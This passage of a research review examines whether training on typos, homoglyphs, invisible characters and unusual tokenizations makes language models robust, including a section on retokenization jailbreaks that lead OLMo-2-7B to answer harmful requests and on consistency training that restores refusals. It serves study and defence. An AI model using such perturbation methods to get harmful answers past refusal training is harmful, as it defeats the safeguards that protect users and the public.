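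The remaining tasks give less support. At a rate of 70%, the Wikipedia typos did more damage than random edits on all four, although real human errors should be the most familiar. This may be partly because some edits in the Wikipedia collection replaced a word with one of different meaning.

Differences in robustness between languages may also reflect training-data exposure. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are more robust in languages with plenty of training data and a Latin script. At a 10% typo rate, Gemma's performance improved by 2.0% in English but fell by 10.6% in Bengali. But Gemma also lost 11.9% in Russian, which is common on the web, and nothing in Greek, which is much less common. Qwen lost 5.6% in English, more than in Russian, German or French. Each language's average also covers a somewhat different set of tests, which makes the averages harder to compare.

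Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with the largest losses in English for almost every model. They attribute this to the English test containing more misspelled verbs and nouns. Neither ranking of languages is a reliable measure of exposure, because the order can change depending on which words are misspelled.

Full-width letters, which are common in Japanese text, are a case closer to homoglyphs. They are wider versions of Latin letters with their own codes. Mibayashi and Ohshima found that switching to them made no difference on average (61.0% correct against 60.9%). In tests by Altıntaş and colleagues, styled letters in English text cut models' accuracy by about half. The exposure hypothesis predicts this result, but the difference could also arise because Japanese questions contain few Latin letters and digits to change, and because some tokenizers convert full-width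 letters to ordinary ones.

### Imperceptible changes to program code

In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) showed three OpenAI models 300 pieces of JavaScript code, each with a description, and asked whether the description matched the code. The models could answer only "Yes" or "No". The researchers then applied each of the four classes of imperceptible change to between 20% and 100% of the code, starting from the beginning. For homoglyphs, the percentage applied only to characters that have an exact look-alike.

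All three models answered every question correctly when the code was clean. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the smallest and largest amounts of change.

| Change | GPT-3.5, June 2023: 20% / 100% | GPT-3.5, January 2024: 20% / 100% | GPT-4o: 20% / 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 72.7 / 16.3 | 46.3 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 2.3 |
| Invisible characters | 65.7 / 47.7 | 66.3 / 56.7 | 1.3 / 0.0 |
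| Deletions | 60.3 / 15.3 | 34.7 / 11.3 | 0.7 / 1.3 |
| Homoglyphs | 86.7 / 67.7 | 84.0 / 64.3 | 1.0 / 0.3 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell gradually as the researchers changed more of the code, while GPT-4o's dropped to almost zero at the smallest amount of change. This doesn't show that the newer model is far more vulnerable, because every description matched its code and the right answer was always "Yes". A program that printed "Yes" without reading anything would have scored 100%. A model could also have scored zero despite interpreting the code perfectly, if it answered "No" because it detected strange characters.

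"No" is a defensible answer, because a strict reviewer might say that broken code does not do what its description says. JavaScript with invisible characters inside its keywords does not run, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that some of the altered code would not compile.

Adding descriptions that don't match would have separated understanding from a habit of saying "No". The useful score would then be

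D = P("Yes" | match) − P("Yes" | no match),

where P is the share of "Yes" answers in each group. A model that always gives the same answer has a D of zero, whichever answer it is. The experiment measured only the first term. The GPT-3.5 results have the same problem, since a fall to 15% is well below the 50% expected from random guessing and suggests that these models, too, increasingly preferred "No".

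Wen and colleagues infer that OpenAI built "deterministic guardrails" into GPT-4o that detect special characters and force a safe answer, but they concede that their design can't establish why the model answered "No". A fixed rule should have caught every altered sample, yet GPT-4o answered "Yes" to 51 of the 6,000. A learned tendency to answer "No" when code looks odd would explain the results about as well.

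GPT-4o can read some kinds of damaged text. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), it solved 90 of 100 school arithmetic problems when it could reason step by step, and 70 after the researchers added typos. That is a large loss for a strong model on a very common kind of noise, but it is much smaller than the collapse on code.

### What each comparison holds constant

Released models differ in at least five ways that could affect robustness: size, tokenizer, post-training, how the input is cleaned before it reaches the model, and training data that the developer has not described. A comparison can isolate the effect of data only if the other four are the same.

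| Comparison | What stays the same | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| mT5 models of different sizes | Tokenizer, training collection | Size |
| Base and instruction-tuned versions of one model | Size, tokenizer, pre-training data | Post-training |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Tokenizer, approximate size | Pre-training data, post-training |
| GPT-OSS-20B and its Japanese-trained versions | Size, original model | Additional training |
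| One model with realistic and random typos | Everything about the model | How much information the typos destroy |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | Nothing that OpenAI has confirmed | Possibly all five |

Most of the studies ran open models locally, which rules out a hidden filter in an online service, though a tokenizer may still clean the text. Wen and colleagues used OpenAI's service, which did not simply strip the odd characters. If it had, GPT-4o would have answered as it did on clean code instead of scoring low.

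*When Is Noise Response Universal?* showed in eight encoders that a short post-training stage can erase large differences left by pre-training.

The answer format also affects how often typos change a model's answers. In the study of quick-decision models, typos changed 10.7% of Qwen3.5-4B's answers when it replied with a single token and 14.9% when it replied in JSON, a structured text format. Robustness results for the same model can therefore differ between studies that use the same typos but different answer formats.

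The two Qwen models provide the closest comparison for testing the exposure hypothesis. Alibaba increased the pre-training data from about 7 trillion tokens for Qwen2 to 18 trillion for Qwen2.5. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, included both in a test of 41 open models on 500 requests to a voice assistant. Typos lowered the score of Qwen2-7B-Instruct by 11.7 points and that of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by only 1.3.

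Typos lowered Qwen2.5's score much less than Qwen2's, but this is not strong evidence that more data helps. Qwen2 fell from 71.8% to about 60%, and Qwen2.5 from 62.4% to about 61%, so they scored almost the same with typos. Qwen2's drop was larger because it scored higher on clean text. The result also rests on one random set of typos, and Alibaba changed the post-training between the two versions.

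The Japanese versions of GPT-OSS-20B are the original model with additional training. Wrong-key typos lowered the original's score by 9.3 points, compared with 6.3 points for the version with further training in Japanese and 9.6 for a version that also had reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers). The extra Japanese text may have helped, and the reinforcement learning may have undone the gain. But a difference of three points is only about 12 of the 384 questions, which is too few to tell whether either effect is real.

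## Whether adding perturbed text to training makes models robust

Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of training data, because the models differ in too many other ways. Controlled experiments avoid this problem by training copies of one model on different data and testing them all on the same input. Most of these experiments use visible typos. One experiment, on a detector of machine-written text, used homoglyphs and invisible characters, and it showed the largest effect of exposure.

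### A detector trained with and without altered text

In *DeBERTa-ConPara*, Mady, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a pre-trained encoder, on 1.55 million labelled English texts to distinguish machine-written from human text. About a third of the texts came from RAID, a public benchmark that includes texts in their original form and with eleven kinds of alteration. The alterations include replacing letters with homoglyphs, inserting zero-width spaces, adding extra spaces, misspelling words, substituting synonyms and paraphrasing.

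The researchers also wrote a normalization program that replaces homoglyphs with the Latin letters they resemble, strips accents, deletes invisible format characters and collapses repeated spaces. They compared detectors trained on raw text with detectors trained on normalized text, and tested each on both kinds of input.

Normalizing the training text also shrank the collection. A text cleaned of homoglyphs, zero-width spaces or extra spaces becomes identical to its original, which is already in the collection, so deduplication discards it. Of 1,892 RAID texts in a sample, only 1,223 distinct ones remained, a loss of 35.4%. These three of the twelve versions would account for only about 25% if all were equally common. Texts with inserted paragraph breaks may explain much of the rest, because after normalization the best detector caught exactly the same share of them as of unaltered texts.

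Normalization therefore removed the examples from which a detector could have learned to handle homoglyphs and zero-width spaces. If RAID's machine-written training texts are spread evenly over the twelve versions, about 33,000 contained homoglyphs before normalization and another 33,000 contained zero-width spaces.

The table shows the percentage of machine-written texts each detector caught at the threshold where it mistakenly flagged 1% of human texts. A detector that guessed at random would catch 1%.

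| Training text | Test text | All texts | Unaltered | Homoglyphs | Zero-width spaces | Extra spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Raw | 79.5 | 95.3 | 11.0 | 1.1 | 95.3 |
| Raw | Raw | 93.8 | 97.2 | 85.8 | 73.8 | 97.2 |
| Normalized | Normalized | 94.5 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Raw | Normalized | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 97.0 |

Comparing the first two rows tests the exposure hypothesis, because the detectors received the same raw input and differed only in their training text. Training on raw text raised detection by 75 points for homoglyphs and 73 points for zero-width spaces, but by one to six points for every other kind of text.

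Each figure comes from a single training run. Three runs of one earlier version differed by up to 10.7 points on this measure, so the small differences mean little, but the two large ones are well outside that range. The large differences also appeared in a second pair of detectors, which received 30 additional statistics about each text, such as its readability. There, training on raw text raised detection from 33% to 90% for homoglyphs and from 11% to 83% for zero-width spaces.

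The detector trained on normalized text also had fewer training texts, but this can't explain the result, because that detector caught unaltered texts almost as often as the other one did. It also did well on texts with extra spaces, although normalization had removed extra spaces from its training data too. An extra space between two words probably does little harm because it doesn't split either word.

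The rise from 11.05% and 1.12% to 96.98% that Mady and colleagues emphasise compares the first row of the table with the last, so both the training text and the test text changed. Normalising the input alone raised the detector in the first row to 95.4%. If a developer knows which characters to expect, cleaning the input is therefore a better defence than exposing the model to them in training. The detector trained on raw text still caught a smaller share of altered texts than of unaltered ones, by 11 percentage points for homoglyphs and 23 for zero-width spaces.

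The experiment is also relevant to the dispute over tokenization. After training on raw text, the loss from homoglyphs fell from 84 points to 11, even though the homoglyphs still made DeBERTa's tokenizer produce about four times as many tokens.

### From a classifier to a language model

A fine-tuned classifier learns under much easier conditions than a language model in pre-training. Every altered text in RAID came with the correct label, just as every noisy sentence in the early translation studies came with the correct translation. Homoglyphs and zero-width spaces each appeared in roughly 2% of the detector's training texts, probably a far larger share than in a web corpus. The test texts also came from the same benchmark as the altered training texts, so the characters were inserted in a way the detector had already been trained on.

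Detecting machine-written text is also easier than solving an arithmetic problem whose text has been altered. A detector can use features of style that survive the alteration, such as sentence length, without working out every altered word, while a language model has to recover the words and numbers to solve the problem. RAID alters human texts in the same ways as machine-written ones, so a detector can't tell them apart by the odd characters alone.

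Mady and colleagues also tested Fast-DetectGPT, a detector that needs no labelled examples because it judges a text by how well a language model can predict it. Using GPT-Neo-2.7B as that model, they measured how often the detector ranked a machine-written text above a human one, where guessing would give 0.5. Normalizing the input raised this figure from 0.60 to 0.88 for zero-width spaces and from 0.68 to 0.87 for homoglyphs. For the other kinds of text, it changed by at most 0.025. GPT-Neo's ordinary pre-training had evidently not made its predictions robust to these two alterations, but the test can't show whether more exposure to them would have done so.

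Noisy fine-tuning can help generative models as well as encoders. *Beyond Clean Text* (2026) studies event detection in Bangla text and finds that training on a mix of clean text and faulty speech transcripts made both kinds of model more robust. Those models also learned from labelled examples.

### Further pre-training on misspelled text

Continued pre-training resembles a language model's original training more closely, because the model learns from unlabeled running text. In *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, Srivastava and Chiang (2026) used it to make Llama-2-7B better at understanding dialects. They trained copies of the model on German, Italian and Arabic web text, either clean or with one of four kinds of artificial noise. Each copy trained on up to 82 million tokens.

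Character noise inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters, with at most one edit per word. Half of the documents stayed clean, and the share of altered words in the others varied at random, so about a quarter of all words contained an error. Another kind of noise split words into tokens in unusual ways without changing their letters. Of the remaining two kinds, one replaced some tokens with random ones, and the other changed spellings to imitate sound differences between dialects.

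The researchers then froze each model, trained a simple classifier on its internal vectors using only examples in the standard language, and tested the classifier on dialects. In the German intent test, for example, it had to recognise what a speaker of Bavarian, South Tyrolean or Swiss German was asking a voice assistant to do. The last column averages the study's scores on all nine tests, three in each language, but it is only a rough summary because it mixes two scoring methods.

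| Further training | German intent | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1 | 48.6 |
| Clean text | 65.4 | 51.4 |
| Unusual token splits | 63.3 | 50.8 |
| Random replacement tokens | 64.1 | 51.4 |
| Dialect-like spellings | 67.4 | 51.3 |
| Character noise | 71.2 | 52.9 |

On the German intent test, training on text with character noise raised the score by 10.1 points, but training on clean text alone raised it by 4.3. Over all nine tests, clean text produced about two thirds of the improvement. Llama-2's original training was mostly in English, so it is not surprising that more German, Italian and Arabic text helped, with or without typos.

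The study's main result is an improvement over the original model in 43 of 45 comparisons, but one of the five training methods counted used clean text. Training with character noise did better than training on clean text on seven of the nine tests. The three other kinds of noise did no better than clean text on average.

Srivastava and Chiang's result for unusual splits matters for the tokenization view. They set the rate of unusual splits so that the number of tokens rose about as much as with character noise. The model therefore had a similar amount of practice with broken words, but it scored slightly lower than after training on clean text. Practice with unusual splits was evidently not enough, and the model seems to have needed practice with changed letters. However, dialect words do have different letters, so this test favours character noise, and the result may not apply to invisible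 characters, which leave the letters unchanged.

The researchers also compared the model's internal vectors for the same German sentence in the standard language and in dialect. The cosine similarity between the two rose from 0.78 in the original model to 0.85 after training on clean text and 0.90 after training on text with character noise. With character noise, larger increases in similarity correlated with larger gains on the tests (0.81), while improvement in predicting the next piece of text had almost no correlation with those gains (0.01). If the same holds for pre-training in general, a model's loss on a clean or noisy corpus may be a poor measure of how well it handles altered words.

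A smaller repeat with Qwen2-7B gave similar results on German intent classification. The model scored 61.9 before further training, 63.5 after training on clean text and 70.3 after training on text with character noise. But the original model did best at finding names in German and Arabic dialects.

### Most of the gain can come from clean examples

In another study, comparison with a control group trained on clean text changes the conclusion more sharply. Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks*, fine-tuned code models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on about 30,000 programming requests and their solutions. In one condition, they perturbed the requests with typos, synonyms, tense changes and other edits, but left the solutions correct. They tested the models on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems. The table gives the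 average percentage of problems solved.

| Fine-tuning | Clean problems | Perturbed problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1 | 6.2 |
| Clean requests | 30.9 | 26.3 |
| Perturbed requests | 29.9 | 26.8 |

Fine-tuning on clean requests raised the score on perturbed problems by 20.1 points. Adding perturbations to the requests raised it by only another half a point, bringing it to more than four times the original score. The effect of the perturbations varied by model. One version of CodeLlama-7B scored 29.3% on perturbed problems after training on perturbed requests, compared with 25.4% after training on clean ones, while DeepSeek-Coder scored 42.4%, compared with 45.2%.

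The paper nonetheless concludes that perturbed data makes models more robust. Its main measure is relative degradation, the share of the clean score that a model loses under perturbation, which averaged 12.8% after clean fine-tuning and 8.2% after perturbed fine-tuning. But this measure also improves when the clean score falls. Here the clean score fell by one point and the perturbed score rose by half a point, a gain that users who misspell their requests would hardly notice.

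The large effect of clean examples fits earlier evidence that base models can understand altered text without answering properly. The original code models may have continued badly written problems incorrectly, and fine-tuning on any clear set of requests and answers may have corrected this. If so, comparing a noise-trained model only with its original version can greatly overstate the effect of exposure to noise.

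### What the model has to predict

The dialect study's method of adding noise came from *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts* (Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa, 2025). Kojima and colleagues trained five language models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on about 64 million tokens of English web text. Half of the documents were clean, and the rest contained inserted, deleted, replaced or swapped letters. They designed the training to avoid teaching the models to write typos.

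Ordinary next-token training on such text would reward a model for predicting the errors. Kojima and colleagues therefore left the altered words out of the targets. At each token of an unaltered word, they trained the model to minimise

L = −Σᵥ P₀(v | clean text so far) × log P(v | noisy text so far),

where v runs over the vocabulary, P₀ is the original model's prediction and P is the prediction of the model in training. The model thus learns to make the same predictions after "the competiton was" as the original model makes after "the competition was". This is a form of consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to altered input as it would to clean input.

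The formula also makes the original model a fair control. If all the training text were clean, P and P₀ would be identical from the start and the model would have nothing to learn, so any improvement must come from the noisy documents.

The researchers compared their method with ordinary next-token training to find out how much the targets mattered. The table shows accuracy at sorting news into four topics, both on clean text and on text with letter edits in half the words.

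| Further training | GPT-2 XL, clean | GPT-2 XL, noisy | Llama 3 8B, clean | Llama 3 8B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.4 | 47.5 | 83.3 | 78.5 |
| Next token, clean text | 54.1 | 36.4 | 68.9 | 73.9 |
| Next token, noisy text | 52.5 | 37.1 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Next token, noisy text, altered words not predicted | 55.6 | 39.0 | 63.3 | 41.1 |
| Matching the original model's predictions | 67.2 | 53.3 | 83.8 | 82.1 |

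With matched predictions, Llama 3 regained most of the accuracy it had lost to noise. Ordinary next-token training on noisy text made both models worse. Llama 3's scores fell to 4.3% and 0.8%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had probably stopped giving valid answers.

Next-token training on clean text also lowered the scores, so the drop doesn't prove that ordinary exposure is harmful. Kojima and colleagues attribute it to unstable training caused by small batches. For GPT-2 XL, training on noisy text was about as harmful as training on clean text. Compared with the clean-text version, the model trained on noisy text scored 1.6 points lower on clean news and 0.7 points higher on noisy news.

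The comparison is better evidence for the supervision claim. Training Llama 3 on the same kind of noisy text produced very different results depending on what the model had to predict. Its score on noisy news rose from 0.8% to 41.1% when it no longer had to predict altered words, and to 82.1% when it also had to match the original model's predictions. A model may therefore gain little from training on noisy text if it mostly has to predict more noisy text.

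The tests also measured different abilities. Kojima and colleagues asked the model to write an answer, so a habit of producing typos could lower its score. The dialect study used a separate classifier on the model's internal vectors, so such a habit would not have affected the score.

### Transfer to kinds of noise missing from training

If the strong diversity claim is right, training on several kinds of perturbation should also help with kinds that the training data lacked. Kojima and colleagues tested this on words with a hyphen inserted, a letter capitalised or a letter masked, none of which were part of the artificial noise used in training. The table shows their results averaged over five models and two tasks, news topics and film reviews. Noise affected half of the words in each case.

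| Noise in the test | Used in training | Original models' loss | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of four letter edits | Yes | 6.6 points | 3.3 points |
| Mixture of hyphens, capitals and masked letters | No | 7.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Hyphens only | No | 4.6 points | 0.8 points |

Training recovered about half of the loss from familiar noise but only a fifth of the loss from new kinds. The hyphen test is the most relevant to invisible characters, because it also puts a foreign symbol between a word's letters, as in "kn-ow". The gain on that test was under a point, even though the training noise had included inserted letters.

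Training on artificial noise transferred better to natural errors. When the researchers replaced words in the test text with real misspellings, this training raised accuracy in 17 of 20 comparisons, usually by one to four points. These misspellings mostly consist of the same letter edits as the artificial noise, so they are a new source of errors more than a new kind. The improvement on dialects is more impressive because dialect spellings follow regular patterns that random edits do not imitate.

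Liu and colleagues compared kinds of character noise using one small model, StarCoderBase-1B. Each row below shows how they altered the fine-tuning requests, and each column shows the alteration used in the test.

| Fine-tuning | Typos | Swapped letters | Changed capitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17.5 | 18.7 | 14.8 |
| Typos | 16.8 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| Swapped letters | 15.4 | 16.8 | 16.3 |
| Changed capitals | 17.3 | 18.1 | 16.3 |

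The model did best on typos and swapped letters after fine-tuning on clean data. All three kinds of noisy training helped on changed capitals, and training on swapped letters helped as much as training on changed capitals. This suggests transfer between kinds of noise, but only weakly, because a gain of 1.5 points is just two or three of the 161 HumanEval problems used here. On problems with character noise, the model scored 16.6% after training on a mixture of typos, rewordings and rewritten sentences, and 15.6% after training on character noise alone. This difference favours more varied training noise but is just as small.

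In the detector experiment, which gives clearer evidence on imperceptible changes, training on other alterations did not make the detector robust to them. Normalization removed homoglyphs and zero-width spaces from the training data but left in misspelled words, synonyms, paraphrases and several other alterations. The detector trained on this data caught only 11% of the texts with homoglyphs and 1% of those with zero-width spaces. Without a detector trained only on unaltered text for comparison, it is impossible to tell whether the other alterations helped a little with homoglyphs. For zero-width spaces, the detector performed at the level of guessing, so any benefit from the other alterations was useless in practice.

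This is strong evidence that a general tolerance of messy text can't be relied on to protect a model from invisible characters, at least for an encoder of this size. Large language models have more ways to recover a broken word, and some can clearly read text full of variation selectors.

### The cost on clean text

In most of these experiments, adding perturbed text to training did little harm to performance on ordinary tasks. Kojima and colleagues tested their models on six English benchmarks, and no score changed by more than 1.1 points. After training on text with character noise, Srivastava and Chiang recorded 95.5% on standard German intents, the same as after training on clean text and slightly above the original 94.2%. The detector trained on raw text did as well on unaltered texts as the one trained on normalized text.

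The code models' scores on clean problems fell a little more, by about one point on average. As Liu and colleagues increased the share of perturbed requests from none to all, the score on clean problems fell by less than five points. They recommend perturbing 50% to 70% of the requests, although the best share differed between models and robustness did not rise steadily with the amount of noise.

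These are all additions to a finished model. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, tested how noise affects a model when it is present from the start. They trained small GPT-2 models on about 8 billion tokens of web text, mixing in sequences of random tokens to imitate the gibberish that decoding errors leave in crawled pages. The next-token loss on clean text rose by only 0.2% when 5% of the data was random, and by about 1% when 20% was random. Simple classifiers that used the models' internal vectors averaged 71.2% accuracy with no noise and 71.3% with 20% noise.

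The researchers explain this with a proof that assumes random sequences and clean text never overlap. A model can then tell from the preceding tokens that it is reading gibberish, so what it learns from the gibberish hardly affects its predictions for normal text.

This shows that noise in the training data does little damage to performance on clean input. The experiment did not test whether it helps with noisy input, and there is little reason to expect that it would. A random sequence has no meaning to recover, so a model can't learn from it to recognize "bank" when a homoglyph replaces one of the letters. The best strategy for a random sequence is to treat all of it as meaningless, while perturbed text requires the model to recover the original meaning.

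The finding that the harm is small also may not apply to perturbed text. A web page with a few homoglyphs is mostly normal words, so it overlaps heavily with clean text and the proof's assumption fails. The results from continued pre-training are a better guide, and they suggest the harm would still be modest if the model didn't have to learn to write the errors.

### Invisible characters in pre-training

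None of these experiments varied how many invisible characters a model saw in pre-training. Mady and colleagues varied this number only in fine-tuning, on labelled data. The two studies of continued pre-training used visible letter edits and unusual splits, and Ru and colleagues changed pre-training but used random tokens. The closest earlier test also used fine-tuning. In it, language models learned to reproduce hidden sequences of invisible characters, and the test measured memorisation.

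The results suggest that a model would learn more per altered word from a normal article with a few stray zero-width spaces than from a page with one in every word, if models learn most from predicting clean words after altered ones. The article provides clean text to predict after each altered word, much as Kojima and colleagues arranged on purpose. Corpus filters are also more likely to keep such an article.

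The small amount of altered text on the web is a bigger obstacle. Training on 64 million tokens with a quarter of the words altered, or roughly ten million altered words, recovered only half of the loss from the same kinds of typos. By the earlier rough estimate, a rare invisible character might occur inside English words only about 150 times in a whole web corpus. Even if that estimate is too low by a factor of a thousand, ordinary web text would contain far fewer examples than these experiments used.

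## Whether exposure protects safe behaviour under deliberate attack

The training experiments so far measured whether a model could label or translate altered text, or solve problems written in it. Safe behaviour raises two further problems. A model may understand an altered harmful request but still fail to refuse it, and an attacker can choose the alteration, whereas typos are more or less random.

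### Reading a request and refusing it

The examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests are nearly all in ordinary encoding. The model may therefore be able to read a harmful request in another form but fail to refuse it, a problem researchers call mismatched generalization.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob tested for this with non-canonical tokenization in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*. They gave 200 harmful requests to OLMo-2-7B-Instruct. With canonical tokenization, the model gave no unsafe answers. With random splits that added 21 to 40 tokens, it gave an unsafe answer in 22.8% of attempts. When they searched over tokenizations, it answered 40.0% of the requests unsafely.

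To test what information the model still encoded, the researchers trained two simple classifiers on its internal vectors at the end of each prompt. One separated harmful requests from harmless ones, and the other sorted harmful requests into six topics. They trained both on canonical text, then applied them to 63 new harmful requests.

| Tokenization | Recognised as harmful | Topic correct |
|---|---|---|
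| Canonical | 100% | 76% |
| Random, with as many added tokens as the search used | 60% | 57% |
| Found by the search | 32% | 59% |

Always guessing the largest topic would be correct 35% of the time. Random splits damaged the information about both harm and topic. The search then removed much more of the information about harm but no more about topic, so the model still retained some of what the request was about.

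The model also still had the ability to refuse. The researchers took the average difference between the model's internal vectors for harmful and harmless prompts and added it back while it answered. The model then refused 79% of the requests that the search had led it to answer. Adding a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

Pre-training on more perturbed text would probably make models better at reading it. It would also improve refusals only if the model linked reading such text to refusing harmful requests written in it, and nothing in ordinary web text requires the model to make that link.

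### Training a model to treat both versions alike

Wolf and colleagues tried to close the gap with consistency training, which Kojima and colleagues had used for typos. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines the method broadly, as training that matches either a model's outputs or its internal vectors and needs no labelled answers. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) used it to make models refuse harmful requests disguised as role-play. The model first answers the plain request, and training then teaches it to give the same answer to the disguised one.

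Developers using this method do not have to write any refusals, and the targets never go out of date because they come from the current model. But the method only extends the model's existing behaviour to altered requests, so if a model answers a harmful request in its plain form, consistency training will teach it to answer the altered form too.

In the version by Wolf and colleagues, a frozen copy of the original model writes a reply y to the prompt in its canonical tokenization, t₀. The model in training receives the same prompt in canonical form and in eight random tokenizations, t₁ to t₈. For each version, the researchers measure how far its predictions for the reply depart from those of the frozen copy:

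dᵢ = Σⱼ Σᵥ P₀(v | t₀, y₍<ⱼ₎) × log [P₀(v | t₀, y₍<ⱼ₎) / P(v | tᵢ, y₍<ⱼ₎)].

Here j runs over the tokens of the reply, v over the vocabulary, and y₍<ⱼ₎ is the reply before token j. P₀ is the frozen copy's prediction and P is the prediction of the model in training. The distance is zero if the two always agree. The training loss is

L = (d₀ + dₐ + d_b) / 3,

where dₐ and d_b are the two largest of the eight distances d₁ to d₈. The term d₀ keeps the model's behaviour on normal prompts from drifting. Using only the two worst splits saves computation, and the researchers found no sign that it affected robustness.

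The loss that Kojima and colleagues used differs from dᵢ mainly by a term that training cannot change.

A second version, representation matching, compares internal vectors instead of predictions. It trains the model to produce the same vectors at the end of a retokenized prompt as the frozen copy produces at the end of the canonical prompt.

Both versions leave the reply in its canonical tokenization. Wolf and colleagues proved that retokenizing only the prompt leaves the best achievable loss unchanged, since the retokenized prompt contains the same information as the original. Retokenizing the reply as well raises that minimum and teaches the model to write non-canonical tokens. In one test of such training, attack success fell to 4.5%, but 42% of the tokens the model wrote were non-canonical. This further supports the supervision claim.

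### Exposure was necessary but not sufficient

The researchers trained OLMo-2-7B on 5,600 prompts, about 28% of them harmful, and ran a new search against each trained version. The table gives the share of 200 new harmful requests that each version answered unsafely and the share of 250 harmless but suspicious-sounding questions that it refused.

| Training | Unsafe answers under attack | Harmless questions refused |
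|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Consistency, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% |
| Consistency, retokenized harmless prompts only | 31.5% | 4.5% |
| Consistency, retokenized harmless and harmful prompts | 2.0% | 6.8% |
| Representation matching, same prompts | 3.8% | 6.4% |
| Standard answers and refusals, same prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% |

The second row supports the exposure hypothesis. Training without retokenized prompts reduced attack success only to 32.5%, with a margin of error of about 6.5 points. Finer splits also reduced attack success more than coarser ones. It was 16.5% with splits that lengthened prompts by 28%, and 2.0% with the finer splits in the main experiment, which made prompts 3.6 times as long.

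The third row shows that training only on retokenized harmless prompts did not restore refusals. The model still gave unsafe answers to 31.5% of the requests, although it had learned to process retokenized text better. For harmful requests, the distance between its final internal vectors for the retokenized and normal versions had fallen by about three quarters. But the classifier for harmful requests recognised only 33% of them under attack, compared with 92% after training on both harmless and harmful prompts.

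Training on standard answers and refusals worked as well against the attack, but it lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks more and, in this run, made the model refuse many more harmless questions. In two other runs, the figures for these refusals were 9% and 11%.

The absolute rates of unsafe answers are probably too high. The researchers used another language model to judge the answers. They checked 56 answers that it had marked as unsafe in an earlier version of the experiment and found that only 39 were harmful. A stricter automatic judge gave lower rates throughout, but the models trained on both kinds of retokenized prompt still did far better than the original model.

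If models need examples of refusals to perturbed requests, as they did here, adding more perturbed web text to pre-training would do little to protect refusals. A web corpus may contain a fair number of words with stray characters inside them, but it can contain very few harmful requests written that way and followed by a refusal.

### More splits or more requests

A single harmful request can be tokenized in an enormous number of ways, so a developer might hope to train on only a few requests, each with many tokenizations. Wolf and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct by cutting the number of distinct prompts to one eighth. They kept eight tokenizations per prompt in one condition and used 64 in the other, which restored the original number of different token sequences.

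The table gives attack success and the change in accuracy on school arithmetic problems, in points. Before training, attack success was 39.4% and accuracy was 75.9%. Representation matching in this test covered the reply as well as the end of the prompt.

| Prompts | Splits per prompt | Matching outputs: attack success | Matching outputs: arithmetic | Matching representations: attack success | Matching representations: arithmetic |
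|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 2.2% | −7.5 | 1.3% | −2.4 |
| One eighth | 8 | 6.0% | −15.9 | 1.8% | −3.9 |
| One eighth | 64 | 20.6% | −25.9 | 1.3% | −5.6 |

With the output-based loss, additional splits did not make up for the missing prompts and made the model worse on both measures. The number of prompts made little difference to representation matching. Each figure comes from one training run, but the contrast is large. The extra splits also gave the canonical prompt less weight in the loss, which could have reduced accuracy, though representation matching used the same weights and lost much less accuracy.

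Diversity in a training set can mean many forms of the same text or many different texts. For output-based training, having many different texts mattered more.

### The cost in ordinary ability

Kojima and colleagues trained models on typos with almost no loss of general ability. Consistency training on retokenized prompts caused a larger loss, especially in smaller models. The table shows the change in points on tests of general knowledge, school arithmetic and following instructions. Representation matching here covers only the end of the prompt.

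| Model | Method | Knowledge | Arithmetic | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Outputs | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | Representations | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Outputs | −2.4 | −7.5 | −21.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Representations | −29.3 | −2.4 | −18.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Outputs | −10.4 | −9.2 | −22.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Representations | −9.5 | −54.1 | −44.0 |

A loss of 54 points in arithmetic would make the Gemma model useless for many purposes. With the version of representation matching that also covered the reply, none of the three models lost more than 14 points.

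### Harmful text in pre-training

The consistency experiments started from finished models, whereas Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) changed pre-training in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They varied the text's content rather than its encoding, training one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of filtered web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. They proposed that a model that has read little toxic text has no clear internal concept of toxicity, so developers cannot suppress toxicity without disturbing other things.

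Toxic text made the models more toxic at first. On one test, the average toxicity of their output rose from 41 to 50 out of 100 when a tenth of the training data came from 4chan. But the toxicity was easier to remove by steering, a technique that shifts a model's internal vectors away from a chosen concept while it writes. Weak steering lowered the score of the model trained on toxic data to 16. The model trained on clean data still scored 20 under strong steering, which also damaged its general text prediction more.

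The researchers then attacked both models with 200 harmful requests, each with extra text optimised to make the model comply. The table gives the share of successful attacks.

| Pre-training data | Not steered | Strongly steered |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | 46% |
| One tenth toxic | 82% | 38.5% |

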